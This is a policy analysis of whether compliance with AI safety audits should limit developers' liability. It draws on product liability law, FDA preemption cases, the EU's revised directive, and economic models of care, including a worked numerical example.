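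Compliance can be conclusive in two situations. First, a defendant isn't negligent for omitting a precaution that the law forbade. Second, a comment in the Restatement allows a judge to rule that a product is not defective because it met a government standard, if the standard is recent, addresses the specific design question in dispute, and came from a thorough process that drew on expertise. The conditions in that comment are a useful test of whether a court should let an AI audit decide a case.

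### Pennsylvania's exclusion of safety standards

A few courts give compliance less weight than the Restatement does. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.*, a mobile scaffold collapsed under Michael Sullivan and seriously injured him. He and Melissa Sullivan sued the manufacturer, Werner, and the retailer, Lowe's, arguing that a user could accidentally rotate the pins that held the platform in place. The trial judge excluded evidence that the scaffold met industry and government standards, and the jury awarded $2.5 million, according to Justia.

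Pennsylvania courts judge a design partly by asking whether the probability and seriousness of harm outweigh the cost of precautions. Werner argued on appeal that this test invites jurors to consider whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably, and that meeting safety standards makes it more likely that it did. The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument in December 2023 because its 2014 decision reforming product liability had not overturned an older ban on evidence of compliance with standards (DLA Piper, 2024). The reasoning behind the ban is that such evidence draws attention to whether the manufacturer acted reasonably, which is a negligence question, while strict liability depends on the condition of the product (Eckert Seamans' *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Precludes Introduction of Evidence of Compliance with Industry Standards*).

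The decision is not very secure, because only three of the six justices joined the main opinion, and a fourth agreed with the result but thought the record inadequate to settle the legal question. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence* also notes that only one other state has such a rule. The division between product and conduct is hard to maintain, too, because an engineering standard is evidence of which precautions are feasible and what they cost, and jurors in a design case have to weigh both. The better argument for the ban is practical, since jurors who hear that a scaffold met the standard may stop considering whether its pins were safe. McGivney & Kluger (2024) also note the court's concern that an entire industry may be making a defective product, and its view that manufacturers shouldn't be able to use minimal standards they helped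 to shape as a defense.

The Pennsylvania rule would probably keep an AI developer's audit certificate out of a strict liability trial but not out of a negligence trial. A plaintiff could therefore keep the certificate out by dropping her negligence claim, if a court accepted that the AI system was a product. The Pennsylvania court's reasoning applies less strongly to the tests behind the certificate. If an auditor asked an assistant ten thousand drug questions and counted the unsafe answers, the error rate would describe the product itself, and a judge could admit it without any mention that the developer had met a standard.

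### Getting an audit report before a jury

Even where compliance is relevant, an audit report can be hard to admit as evidence. It was written out of court by someone who may not testify, and the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have largely copied, restrict the use of such documents in several ways.

Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet, as the discussion of California's clause showed. But in the suit over the stomach haemorrhage, a judge might still exclude an audit as misleading if it covered a different model version or security against hackers.

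Hearsay is a harder objection to overcome. If the developer offers the report to prove that its assistant was safe, the plaintiff can object that she cannot cross-examine the auditor. The developer's best reply is the business records exception, which covers records an organisation makes as a regular part of its work. But judges may refuse a record if the way it was prepared suggests it is untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court kept out a railway engineer's account of an accident because the railway had prepared it mainly for use in litigation. The more a law rewards audits in court, the easier it is for a plaintiff to argue that the developer commissioned the report with a lawsuit in mind. California's version of the exception is narrower because it covers records of acts, conditions and events, and an auditor's conclusion that a model is acceptably safe is an opinion.

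A plaintiff who wants to use a damaging report faces the same hearsay objection. She can normally introduce the developer's own emails and test results, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. An outside auditor's findings are not the developer's statements unless the developer adopted them or the auditor was acting as its agent. The auditor's independence makes it more believable, but also makes agency difficult to prove. The plaintiff can avoid the objection by offering the report for another purpose, such as showing that the developer had been warned about drug interactions, whether or not the warning was correct. Similarly, the developer can offer a clean report to show why it thought the release was safe. In both cases, the judge can instruct jurors not to treat the report as proof that its contents are true.

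Government reports are easier to admit as evidence than private audits. An exception to the federal hearsay rule covers the factual findings of a legally authorised investigation by a public office, unless they appear untrustworthy. The Supreme Court held in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) that these findings can include conclusions based on the facts. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private firm, so its report would probably not fall within the exception even if the state licensed the firm.

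Most audits will reach the jury through a witness. The auditor can testify as an expert, but under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) a federal judge must first decide whether the audit method is reliable. The judge may ask whether anyone has tested it, how often it gives wrong results, what standards control its use and whether specialists accept it. A chemist who measures lead in blood can easily answer these questions, but an auditor who concludes that a model is unlikely to deceive its users would struggle to give an error rate because the field lacks settled methods. Another expert may base an opinion on the audit report if specialists reasonably rely on such documents, but the federal rules generally prevent the side that calls the expert from using that testimony to read the report to the jury.

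These rules affect developers long before a trial. A report that states its methods, the model version and the conditions under which its findings hold is much easier to defend in court than a one-page certificate. It also helps if the auditor is willing to be cross-examined. A developer who wants legal value from an audit therefore has some reason to pay for a better one, as long as the law doesn't give a certificate alone the same value.

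### When federal approval ends the suit

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, takes the decision away from the jury. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The law firm Spilman Thomas & Battle notes that Congress included no similar express clause in the rest of the statute governing food and drugs.

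In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst during an operation to open Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the 1976 clause barred ordinary common-law claims over such a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling bars claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in matters such as design, testing, manufacture and labelling, to the extent that they would add to the federal requirements. A patient can still sue a manufacturer for breaching a state duty that matches a federal one, for example by departing from the approved design.

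The thoroughness of the FDA's review was central to the decision. The U.S. Department of Justice told the Court that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed suits over a device cleared through the shorter "510(k)" process, in which the FDA spent an average of 20 hours checking whether a device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A finding of equivalence does not impose a federal safety requirement, so the state claim did not conflict with one.

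Drugs go through review at least as demanding as that for the riskiest devices, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label didn't block a lawsuit. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method that allowed it to enter an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but didn't forbid the method. A Vermont jury awarded $7.4 million, and the Court upheld the verdict 6–3. Congress had written no preemption clause for prescription drugs, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission. To block the suit, Wyeth would have needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

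Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because a generic label must match the brand-name label and its manufacturer cannot change it alone. The cases came out differently because the defendant in Levine's case was free to do more and the generic makers were not. An IVO's approval would not stop an AI developer from taking further precautions, such as testing drug questions more thoroughly, so the reasoning in *Mensing* would not protect the developer. An audit could block a suit only if legislators gave it that effect, as Ohio's bill would.

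Courts occasionally find preemption even when Congress has tried to preserve lawsuits. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda and sued because it had no airbag. The federal standard then let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and under the statute, compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still blocked the suit 5–4, because regulators had deliberately sought a mix of restraints, phased in gradually, and a verdict for Geier would have required airbags immediately. A federal AI standard that let developers choose between safeguards might lead to a similar dispute.

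### State presumptions for approved drugs

Some states gave manufacturers protection that federal law did not, and Michigan went furthest. Under a statute in force from 1996, an FDA-approved drug was not defective, and its manufacturer was not liable, if the drug and its label complied with the approval when they left the company's control. The affirmative defence in California's abandoned 2025 draft was similar. Michigan's statute made exceptions for bribery and for withholding or misrepresenting information that would have changed the FDA's decision.

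The exception for deceit soon became hard to use. The Supreme Court had held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that a private plaintiff could not sue a company under state law for defrauding the FDA, because policing such fraud was the agency's job. A federal appeals court then held in 2004 that a Michigan plaintiff could rely on the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split 4–4 on the question in 2008. Legislators had included the exception to keep companies honest, but it failed in many cases because victims had no right to prove the deceit. They repealed the immunity in December 2023, effective early the next year.

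Ohio's AI bill also lets plaintiffs overcome its presumption by showing that the developer deceived the auditor. The problem in Michigan arose because the deceived regulator was federal, so it should not arise with an IVO that Ohio licenses. It could recur if a federal agency took over licensing and a state presumption depended on the developer being candid with a federally licensed auditor.

Other states have milder rules. New Jersey presumes that a warning approved by the FDA is adequate. Ohio bars punitive damages over most approved drugs but allows ordinary compensation. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a risk covered by a mandatory federal safety standard that its product met, but a plaintiff may rebut this by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public. Ohio's AI bill does not allow this rebuttal, so a woman harmed by an assistant that met a weak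 standard would have to prove misconduct by the developer. Under a rule like Texas's, she could win by proving that the standard was inadequate.

### The argument for an FDA compliance defence

The economist W. Kip Viscusi and three colleagues argue in *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation* (1994) that FDA compliance should be a defence. They say the agency already tends to be too cautious. Officials face public anger and hearings in Congress if they approve a dangerous drug, but very little if they delay a good one, because the patients it would have saved seldom learn that it existed. Lawsuits add to the pressure for caution, since jurors see the patient the drug injured but not those it helped. Manufacturers respond by raising prices, withdrawing useful products or adding so many warnings that doctors miss the important ones. A friend-of-the-court brief published by Hollingsworth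 LLP (2020) makes the same case for both drug approval and labelling. Viscusi would give the defence only to companies that had disclosed what they knew to the agency.

The argument depends on the regulator being strict and well informed. In *Preemption and Regulatory Failure*, the law professor David Vladeck urges courts to be wary of government efforts to shield industry from tort liability. He and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, later argued that the agency needs the information that lawsuits uncover to monitor drugs after approval. The Supreme Court majority in *Wyeth* similarly noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers had better access to information about them.

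A simple calculation supports the critics. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that none of them has the reaction is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. The FDA could review that trial perfectly and still approve the drug, and if a million people then took it, about 100 would die. Serious harm can emerge years after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it was approved, and in 2007 agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement fund for users who had suffered heart attacks or strokes.

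Viscusi and his critics are partly talking about different stages of regulation. An agency can be too cautious before a product goes on sale and too weak afterwards. A compliance defence that covered only the risks the agency had considered, and let people sue over risks that emerged later, would answer much of the critics' objection. It would also lead to a lot of litigation about when the company first knew of a risk.

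### What happened when approval weakened lawsuits

The most optimistic evidence about blocking lawsuits comes from vaccines. In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010) studied a programme that, from October 1988, diverted most claims against vaccine makers to a compensation fund financed by an excise tax on each dose. They reasoned that if the FDA already demands more safety than lawsuits would, removing the lawsuits lowers prices without making products more dangerous.

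Prices changed roughly as predicted. The vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) had attracted many lawsuits over its pertussis component, while the version without pertussis had attracted few. In 1975 the two cost 76 and 74 cents. By 1986 the price gap was $14.58, which Philipson and colleagues attribute to liability. Between 1988 and 1995 the price of DTP fell by 34% and the prices of the other heavily litigated vaccines fell by 22% to 31%, while the prices of two vaccines with little litigation held steady or rose.

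These prices exclude the tax. DTP fell by about $4 a dose, from $11.78 to $7.73, but the tax on it was $4.56. Buyers may have paid as much as before, with part of the money going to injured children instead of lawyers and insurers. Philipson and colleagues report similar results with the tax included, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Their estimate that the lower price raised the combined benefit to buyers and sellers by 11% therefore needs caution.

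In a comparison of adverse event reports, five vaccines introduced before the programme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and eight introduced later averaged 9.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because anyone can file a report, nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the event, and the two groups protect against different diseases. The programme also continued to compensate victims, paying an average of about $1 million per successful claim by 2009. It shows that lawmakers can replace lawsuits with a strict regulator and a generous fund, which is a different policy from giving developers a defence and victims nothing in return.

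An earlier calibration by Philipson and Sun estimated that exempting well-regulated drug activities from liability could benefit American consumers by between $48 billion and $755 billion a year. The range is wide because little was known about liability's share of drug costs, and it is a poor guide to the size of the gain.

*Riegel* offers a cleaner test because it protected devices with premarket approval but left 510(k) devices exposed to lawsuits. In *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020), Gentry and McMichael found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after the ruling relative to those in low-risk categories. Companies evidently responded to the reduced liability. The increase could mean that patients got valuable devices that fear of lawsuits had held back, or that companies took risks they would once have avoided. Approval counts can't distinguish between these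 explanations because they don't measure injuries.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) follows 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. After *Riegel*, large-scale litigation over devices with premarket approval fell compared with litigation over high-risk 510(k) devices. During active litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the affected category in a given year. Submissions recovered around the second year after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after a suit had fewer reported injuries and deaths than earlier ones, and injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Firms also filed more safety-related patents during litigation.

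If lawsuits make devices safer and *Riegel* reduced lawsuits, the ruling probably made devices somewhat less safe. But Galasso and Luo tested those two steps only separately. They also had no data on how often doctors used each device, so a fall in injuries could partly reflect doctors using a device less often, or avoiding a controversial device for their sickest patients.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) is the study closest to the question of an audit defence. It compares medical devices that the FDA moved to a lighter category of regulation with similar devices that it did not move. Some devices moved from the strictest class to the middle one, and their manufacturers kept a compliance defence. Others moved from the middle class to the lowest, where manufacturers had no review before sale and no protection in court.

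The devices that lost both became safer. Hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61% to 71% a year relative to the comparison devices, and the probability that a year's patents included one emphasising safety roughly doubled. Deaths also appeared to fall, though from a base of only 0.2 a year per device type. Devices that kept the defence showed no consistent change, and may have caused more hospitalisations. The improvement came mostly from larger firms, which have assets to lose, while a small firm can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA deregulated a further group of devices whose manufacturers already had no compliance defence, and the safety of those devices did not change.

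That last comparison makes liability a persuasive explanation, since deregulation alone apparently did nothing. But the FDA chose devices with few reported problems, so the results may not apply to riskier ones. The lost defence was also legally uncertain, because *Lohr* had allowed suits over many devices in the middle risk class from 1996, and it is a little surprising that losing partial protection would have such a large effect. Rogers also estimates that the share of serious incidents fell after deregulation only for device types that had been on the market for about 63 years or more. Younger devices, whose ways of failing were less familiar, did worse. AI assistants are far younger than 63 years, so the study does not support relying on lawsuits alone to keep AI safe.

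Rogers's results and the vaccine evidence together suggest that a compliance defence does more harm when the approval process is less demanding. Where regulators required large clinical trials, nobody has clearly shown that fewer lawsuits led to more injuries. Where regulators mainly checked whether a device resembled an older one, the defence seems to have weakened the incentive to make it safer.

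### What FDA review has that an AI audit lacks

Lack of effort is not the main problem with AI auditing. Six people working full time for 11 weeks, about the scale of METR's recent work at Anthropic, would work more than 2,600 hours, over twice the FDA's average for a premarket application. But METR's evaluators spent that time on one question about AI research, whereas the FDA decides whether a particular product is safe and effective enough to sell.

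The most important difference is that the FDA can refuse approval. A manufacturer whose application fails cannot sell the device, so approval separates products that met the standard from those that did not. A developer in California may release a model with no audit or after a bad report. Philipson and colleagues' argument for removing liability works only if the regulator forces firms to be safer than they would otherwise choose to be, which a voluntary audit cannot do.

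FDA approval also applies to a fixed product. A manufacturer that wants to change the design of a device with premarket approval must usually apply again, and a substantial change can require the equivalent of a new application. AI developers change their systems far more often. An IVO could require a fresh audit after each major update, but someone would have to decide which updates count as major when a small adjustment to training can alter many of a system's answers.

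The agency knows what evidence to ask for. Drug companies test drugs on people in three phases, and an application for device approval must describe the manufacturing methods, any relevant performance standard and the proposed labelling. There is no similar agreement on which tests would show that a general-purpose assistant gives safe medical answers. A developer and its auditor can choose the questions, and a jury may not be able to tell a good score on an easy set from a good score on a hard one.

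Finally, the FDA collects reports of injuries after a product goes on sale. From 1999 to 2019, it kept 5.8 million reports on about 100 types of device out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made litigation more likely, but the hidden ones made no difference. Patients and their lawyers evidently need to see a pattern of injuries before they can act on it. No American agency runs such a public register for AI answers, and an audit before release is a poor substitute because it can miss rare faults. An auditor who asks 10,000 questions has a 99% chance of missing a fault that appears once in a million answers.

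Under the Restatement, compliance with a government standard can decide a case if the standard is recent, addresses the precise risk that injured the plaintiff, and went through a thorough public process. AI audits are recent, but few address the precise risk at issue, and no public body has put their standards through a thorough process. For now, that is a good reason for courts to treat audits as evidence that does not decide the case.

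### Federal proposals on AI

Congress has not enacted a general rule on how AI audits affect state lawsuits. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, comes closest to a federal version of the IVO schemes. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The IVO would report twice a year on whether the developer was complying with the act and whether its safety plans were adequate. A federal centre would license the IVOs, review their findings and refer problems to the attorney general.

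The committee's summary mentions no rule for civil suits. If Congress passed such a law without a rule for them, courts would ordinarily treat compliance as evidence and would block a state claim only if it conflicted with the federal scheme. If Congress added a preemption clause, its effect would depend heavily on its wording. After *Riegel*, a ban on state "requirements" can block negligence suits as well as state regulations. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not block common-law claims.

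Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would expand developers' liability by exposing them to federal claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. Plaintiffs would not have to identify an alternative design if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) notes that the draft expressly preserves bodies of common law, though some of its provisions would override conflicting state rules. The draft's annual audits for high-risk systems look for bias and discrimination against political viewpoints, so a clean result would be nearly useless to a developer accused of causing a physical injury.

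Newer bills would leave more state law in place. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), neither Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act nor the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could not claim to have met one. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help patients harmed when an AI agent broke into their hospital's computers, but probably not a user who followed bad advice. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Courts might admit their findings as the report of a public office, which would make them more useful to either side than a private audit.

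### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. This partly settles whether software is a product, a question American courts have left open. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, so a developer might argue that an AI system's sentence about ibuprofen is information. The injured user would reply that the defect lay in the system that produced it. The new rules can also cover older models if their manufacturer substantially modifies them, because they then count as newly placed on the market.

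Courts must consider relevant safety requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Meeting the requirements creates no presumption in the manufacturer's favour, and compliance is a full defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A certificate under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, could therefore help a developer avoid the presumption but could not defeat the claim.

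The directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which may well include audit reports, and can presume a defect if it refuses. A court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if she shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, and a thorough audit of the risk at issue would be among its best evidence.

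An audit done at release would become less useful with each update. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defense is not available if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, that was within the manufacturer's control.

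## How audit evidence changes the care a developer chooses

The studies of medical devices suggest that a compliance defence does the most damage where approval is easy to get. The economic theory of accidents explains why and gives a rough test of how strict an audit must be before courts should count it in a developer's favour.

### When lawsuits work and when they fall short

Economists treat care as something a firm buys to lower the chance of an accident. The best amount for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys two rules that lead a firm to that amount if courts work perfectly. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm it causes, so its costs are the same as society's. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the court's standard. If that standard is the best amount for society, the firm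 will meet it exactly, because less care would make it liable for all the harm and more would gain it nothing.

Both results assume that victims always sue and that the firm can always pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, drops those assumptions. The firms in this model are indifferent to risk, and each knows how much harm its own accidents would do. A firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

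*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at care level *x*, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of *h* and *y*, since a firm cannot lose more than it has. The firm takes the best level of care only if victims are certain to sue and its assets cover the harm. Otherwise it takes too little. Once the harm exceeds its assets, the firm has no reason to take more care as the harm grows further.

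A regulator can require care from every firm, including those that could never pay for an accident. But in the model, the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry, so it must set one standard for all firms. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so it requires too much care from the safest firms and too little from the most dangerous. Regulation therefore works better than lawsuits when firms are poor, victims seldom sue, or firms pose similar dangers.

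Often the best policy is to use both regulation and lawsuits. In Shavell's numerical example, firms' accidents would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator acting alone should require $86.12 of care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, the regulator should require only $70. That minimum affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because fear of being sued leads the others to spend more. If firms have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of suit, lawsuits add nothing, and the regulator should require $86.12.

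Now suppose that meeting the $70 standard ended every lawsuit. Firms that had been spending more would cut back to $70, which is too little even for a firm that poses average danger. The low standard was good policy only because firms that met it could still be liable. A low audit standard is therefore tolerable under California's clause, which lets a jury find that the developer should have done more, but it would be far too low under Ohio's bill, which would protect an honest developer that was merely negligent.

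Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each method costs to run. For AI, developers usually know their own systems best, which favours lawsuits. But many victims will never sue, and a small developer could not pay for a serious accident, and both facts favour checks made in advance. An auditor that has tested many companies' models may also know of a danger that one developer underestimates. In Shavell's model, regulation does better when firms underestimate a risk.

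Lawsuits have a cost advantage over regulation. Shavell (2013), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, observes that a court examines a firm's conduct only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check firms whether or not anything has gone wrong. A court can therefore afford to look more closely. An annual audit might sample a developer's testing across hundreds of subjects, whereas the suit over the stomach haemorrhage would examine everything the developer knew about one drug interaction.

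### How uncertainty about the standard distorts care

A developer has to choose its precautions before any court has decided what reasonable care requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, model a firm that knows only the range of standards a court might apply. This uncertainty weakens the firm's reason to take care, because a careless firm may escape liability. It also gives the firm a reason to take extra care, because each additional precaution improves its chance of paying nothing. That chance is valuable because courts often make a negligent defendant pay for the whole harm, including harm that proper care might not have prevented. The firm may therefore take too much care or too little, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. If courts made defendants pay only for the additional harm that carelessness caused,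 uncertainty could only lead to too little care.

Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, proved part of this: when the possible standards are spread evenly around the best level of care, a little uncertainty leads to too much care. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, extended the analysis and asked whether a safety regulation could correct the errors. The underlying working paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), assumes a firm that can always pay and victims who always sue, so that uncertainty is the only thing that can go wrong. The firm adds care until

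*C*′(*x*) = −*A*′(*x*)*R*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*f*(*x*)

The left side is the cost of a little more care. On the right, *A* is the expected harm, *R* is the chance that the court's standard exceeds the firm's care, and *f* measures how likely the standard is to fall at the firm's level of care. The first term on the right is the "injury effect", in which more care means less harm to pay for. The second is the "liability effect", in which more care means a better chance of not paying. When the firm has almost no idea what the standard will be, *f* is small everywhere and the firm takes too little care. When it can guess the standard closely, *f* is large near the best level of care and the firm takes too much. The firm also tends to take too little care if extra precautions are expensive.

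A regulatory minimum always increases care in this model, because the firm learns that no court will set the standard lower. It is an improvement only if the firm would otherwise have taken too little care, and even then the regulator should set the minimum below the best level of care. Kolstad and colleagues warn that these results depend on how the firm revises its expectations when it learns of the minimum. They also assume that compliance is not a complete defence. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs a further, mild assumption.

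Kolstad and colleagues' example of severe uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology. General-purpose AI is a reasonable modern equivalent, so the theory predicts that negligence law alone will produce too little care. An audit against a published standard could help by showing the developer more clearly what a court will expect. Developers might welcome this too. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports a finding that uncertainty hurts firms when worse violations are more likely to attract enforcement. But a certificate that ends the case replaces the court's standard with the auditor's instead of making the court's standard clearer.

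### A worked example

Suppose an AI system might cause an accident that costs its victims $100 million. The figures here are invented and leave out legal fees. The chance of an accident is 10% a year, or 4% if the developer spends $4 million a year on real safety work. After an accident, courts hold a careless developer liable 70% of the time and a careful one 30% of the time. The developer can pay any damages in full.

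Carelessness costs the developer 10% × 70% × $100 million, or $7.0 million a year on average. Care costs $4 million plus 4% × 30% × $100 million, or $5.2 million. The developer saves $1.8 million by being careful.

Safety work cuts the developer's expected liability from $7.0 million to $1.2 million, so the developer would pay up to $5.8 million for it. That is close to the $6 million of expected harm the work prevents, so the incentive is about right. Of the $5.8 million, $4.2 million comes from having fewer accidents (the injury effect) and $1.6 million from winning more of the lawsuits that remain (the liability effect).

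These add up so well partly by luck. If courts couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones and held both liable half the time, the developer would be willing to pay only $3 million for the safety work, so it would not do it. If courts never made a mistake and required the work, the developer would be willing to pay up to $10 million, more than the work is worth.

Now suppose the developer can use an audit in its defense, and that passing halves the plaintiff's chance of winning, while failing or not having an audit has no effect. Careful developers pass 90% of the time, so their expected liability falls from $1.2 million to $0.66 million and the total cost of care falls to $4.66 million. How this affects the choice between care and carelessness depends on how often careless developers pass.

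If careless developers pass the audit 5% of the time, carelessness costs $6.83 million, and the advantage of care grows from $1.8 million without an audit to about $2.2 million. If they pass 20% of the time, carelessness costs $6.3 million and the advantage shrinks to $1.64 million, so an audit that catches four out of five careless developers makes care slightly less attractive than no audit would. If they pass 90% of the time, carelessness costs $3.85 million and is cheaper than care.

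The result at 20% is explained by how much each developer saves by passing the audit. A pass cuts the careless developer's bill from $7.0 million to $3.5 million, and the careful developer's from $1.2 million to $0.6 million. The careless developer passes much less often but saves much more when it does.

The saving that a developer can expect from an audit is the product of five numbers:

- the proportion by which a pass cuts the plaintiff's chance of winning;
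- the developer's pass rate;
- its chance of causing harm;
- its chance of being liable if it does;
- the size of the harm.

If the other factors are the same for both developers, defensive use of an audit strengthens the incentive for care only if pass rate × chance of harm × chance of liability is larger for the careful developer than for the careless one. Here that product is 90% × 4% × 30%, or 1.08%, for the careful developer and 7% of the pass rate for the careless one. Defensive use therefore helps only if careless developers pass less than about 15% of the time. An auditor must be nearly six times as likely to pass a careful developer as a careless one, because the careless developer's expected liability is nearly six times as large.

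The legal weight of a pass changes how much the developer saves or loses by being careful on either side of that 15% line, but it doesn't move the line. The table shows how much the developer saves by being careful at three weights. A negative figure means that carelessness is cheaper. Without an audit, the saving is $1.80 million.

| Careless developers who pass | Pass cuts the plaintiff's chance by a tenth | Pass cuts it by half | Pass ends the lawsuit |
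|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.87m | $2.17m | $2.53m |
| 20% | $1.77m | $1.64m | $1.48m |
| 90% | $1.28m | −$0.81m | −$3.42m |

California's clause probably belongs near the left-hand column and Ohio's presumption near the right. If jurors treat an audit as slight evidence, even an auditor who passes nearly everyone only modestly weakens the incentive to take care. If a pass ends the lawsuit, the share of careless developers who must pass before carelessness becomes cheaper than care drops from 67% to 41%. Giving audits heavy weight is therefore worthwhile only if the auditor is known to be strict. Ball's certification proposal asks auditors to check for a "heightened standard of care", which in this example means that careless developers rarely pass. Competition between auditors makes that hard to achieve, and developers can also spend money on what auditors look at.

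Audits are most useful where courts are bad at judging care. If courts held careless developers liable 90% of the time and careful ones 10%, an audit would help only if careless developers passed less than 4% of the time. If courts held both liable half the time, that threshold would rise to 36%. This supports using audits in AI cases, where juries may struggle to judge the evidence. It also supports keeping discovery, since internal company documents help courts distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

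The same condition determines which developers want to be audited. If careless developers pass 20% of the time, the audit saves them an average of $700,000 a year and saves careful developers $540,000, so an auditor that charged $600,000 would attract only careless developers. If careless developers pass 5% of the time, the audit saves them only $175,000, and neither group would pay the $600,000 fee.

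### When liability is too weak for a defence to matter

Many AI cases will be harder for plaintiffs to win than this one. Suppose courts hold careless developers liable 30% of the time and careful ones 25%. A developer then expects to pay $3.0 million if it is careless and $5.0 million, including the safety work, if it is careful. It saves money by being careless, even though the safety work would prevent $6 million of harm for $4 million.

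A strict audit that passes 5% of careless developers easily satisfies the condition, but it leaves carelessness cheaper. If a pass halves the plaintiff's chance of winning, being careful costs a developer $4.55 million and being careless costs $2.93 million. Even a perfect audit that ended every suit against a careful developer would save it only $1 million, which is half the $2 million gap that exists without an audit. The problem here is that careless developers pay too little, and reducing what careful developers pay doesn't fix that.

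Adverse use makes carelessness more expensive. Suppose that failing an audit, or not having one, raises the chance of liability to 90%, while passing still halves it. A careless developer fails 95% of the time, so carelessness now costs about $8.6 million. A careful developer fails 10% of the time, so care costs about $4.8 million. Nearly all of the change comes from adverse use. If passing did not reduce the chance of liability, carelessness would cost $8.7 million and care about $5.3 million.

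The effect of adverse use on care also depends much less on the auditor's accuracy. Adverse use increases care if the product of three numbers is larger for careless developers than for careful ones: the audit failure rate, the chance of harm, and the increase in the chance of liability. Since careless developers cause more accidents, this can hold even if the auditor fails careful and careless developers equally often.

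But audit evidence can also push a developer to spend too much on safety. With a 90% chance of liability after a failure, the developer would pay up to $7.8 million for safety work that prevents $6 million of harm. A careful developer that happened to fail would be almost as likely to be held liable as a careless one. Developers would also have a reason not to commission tests whose results might be used against them, unless having no audit was just as damaging.

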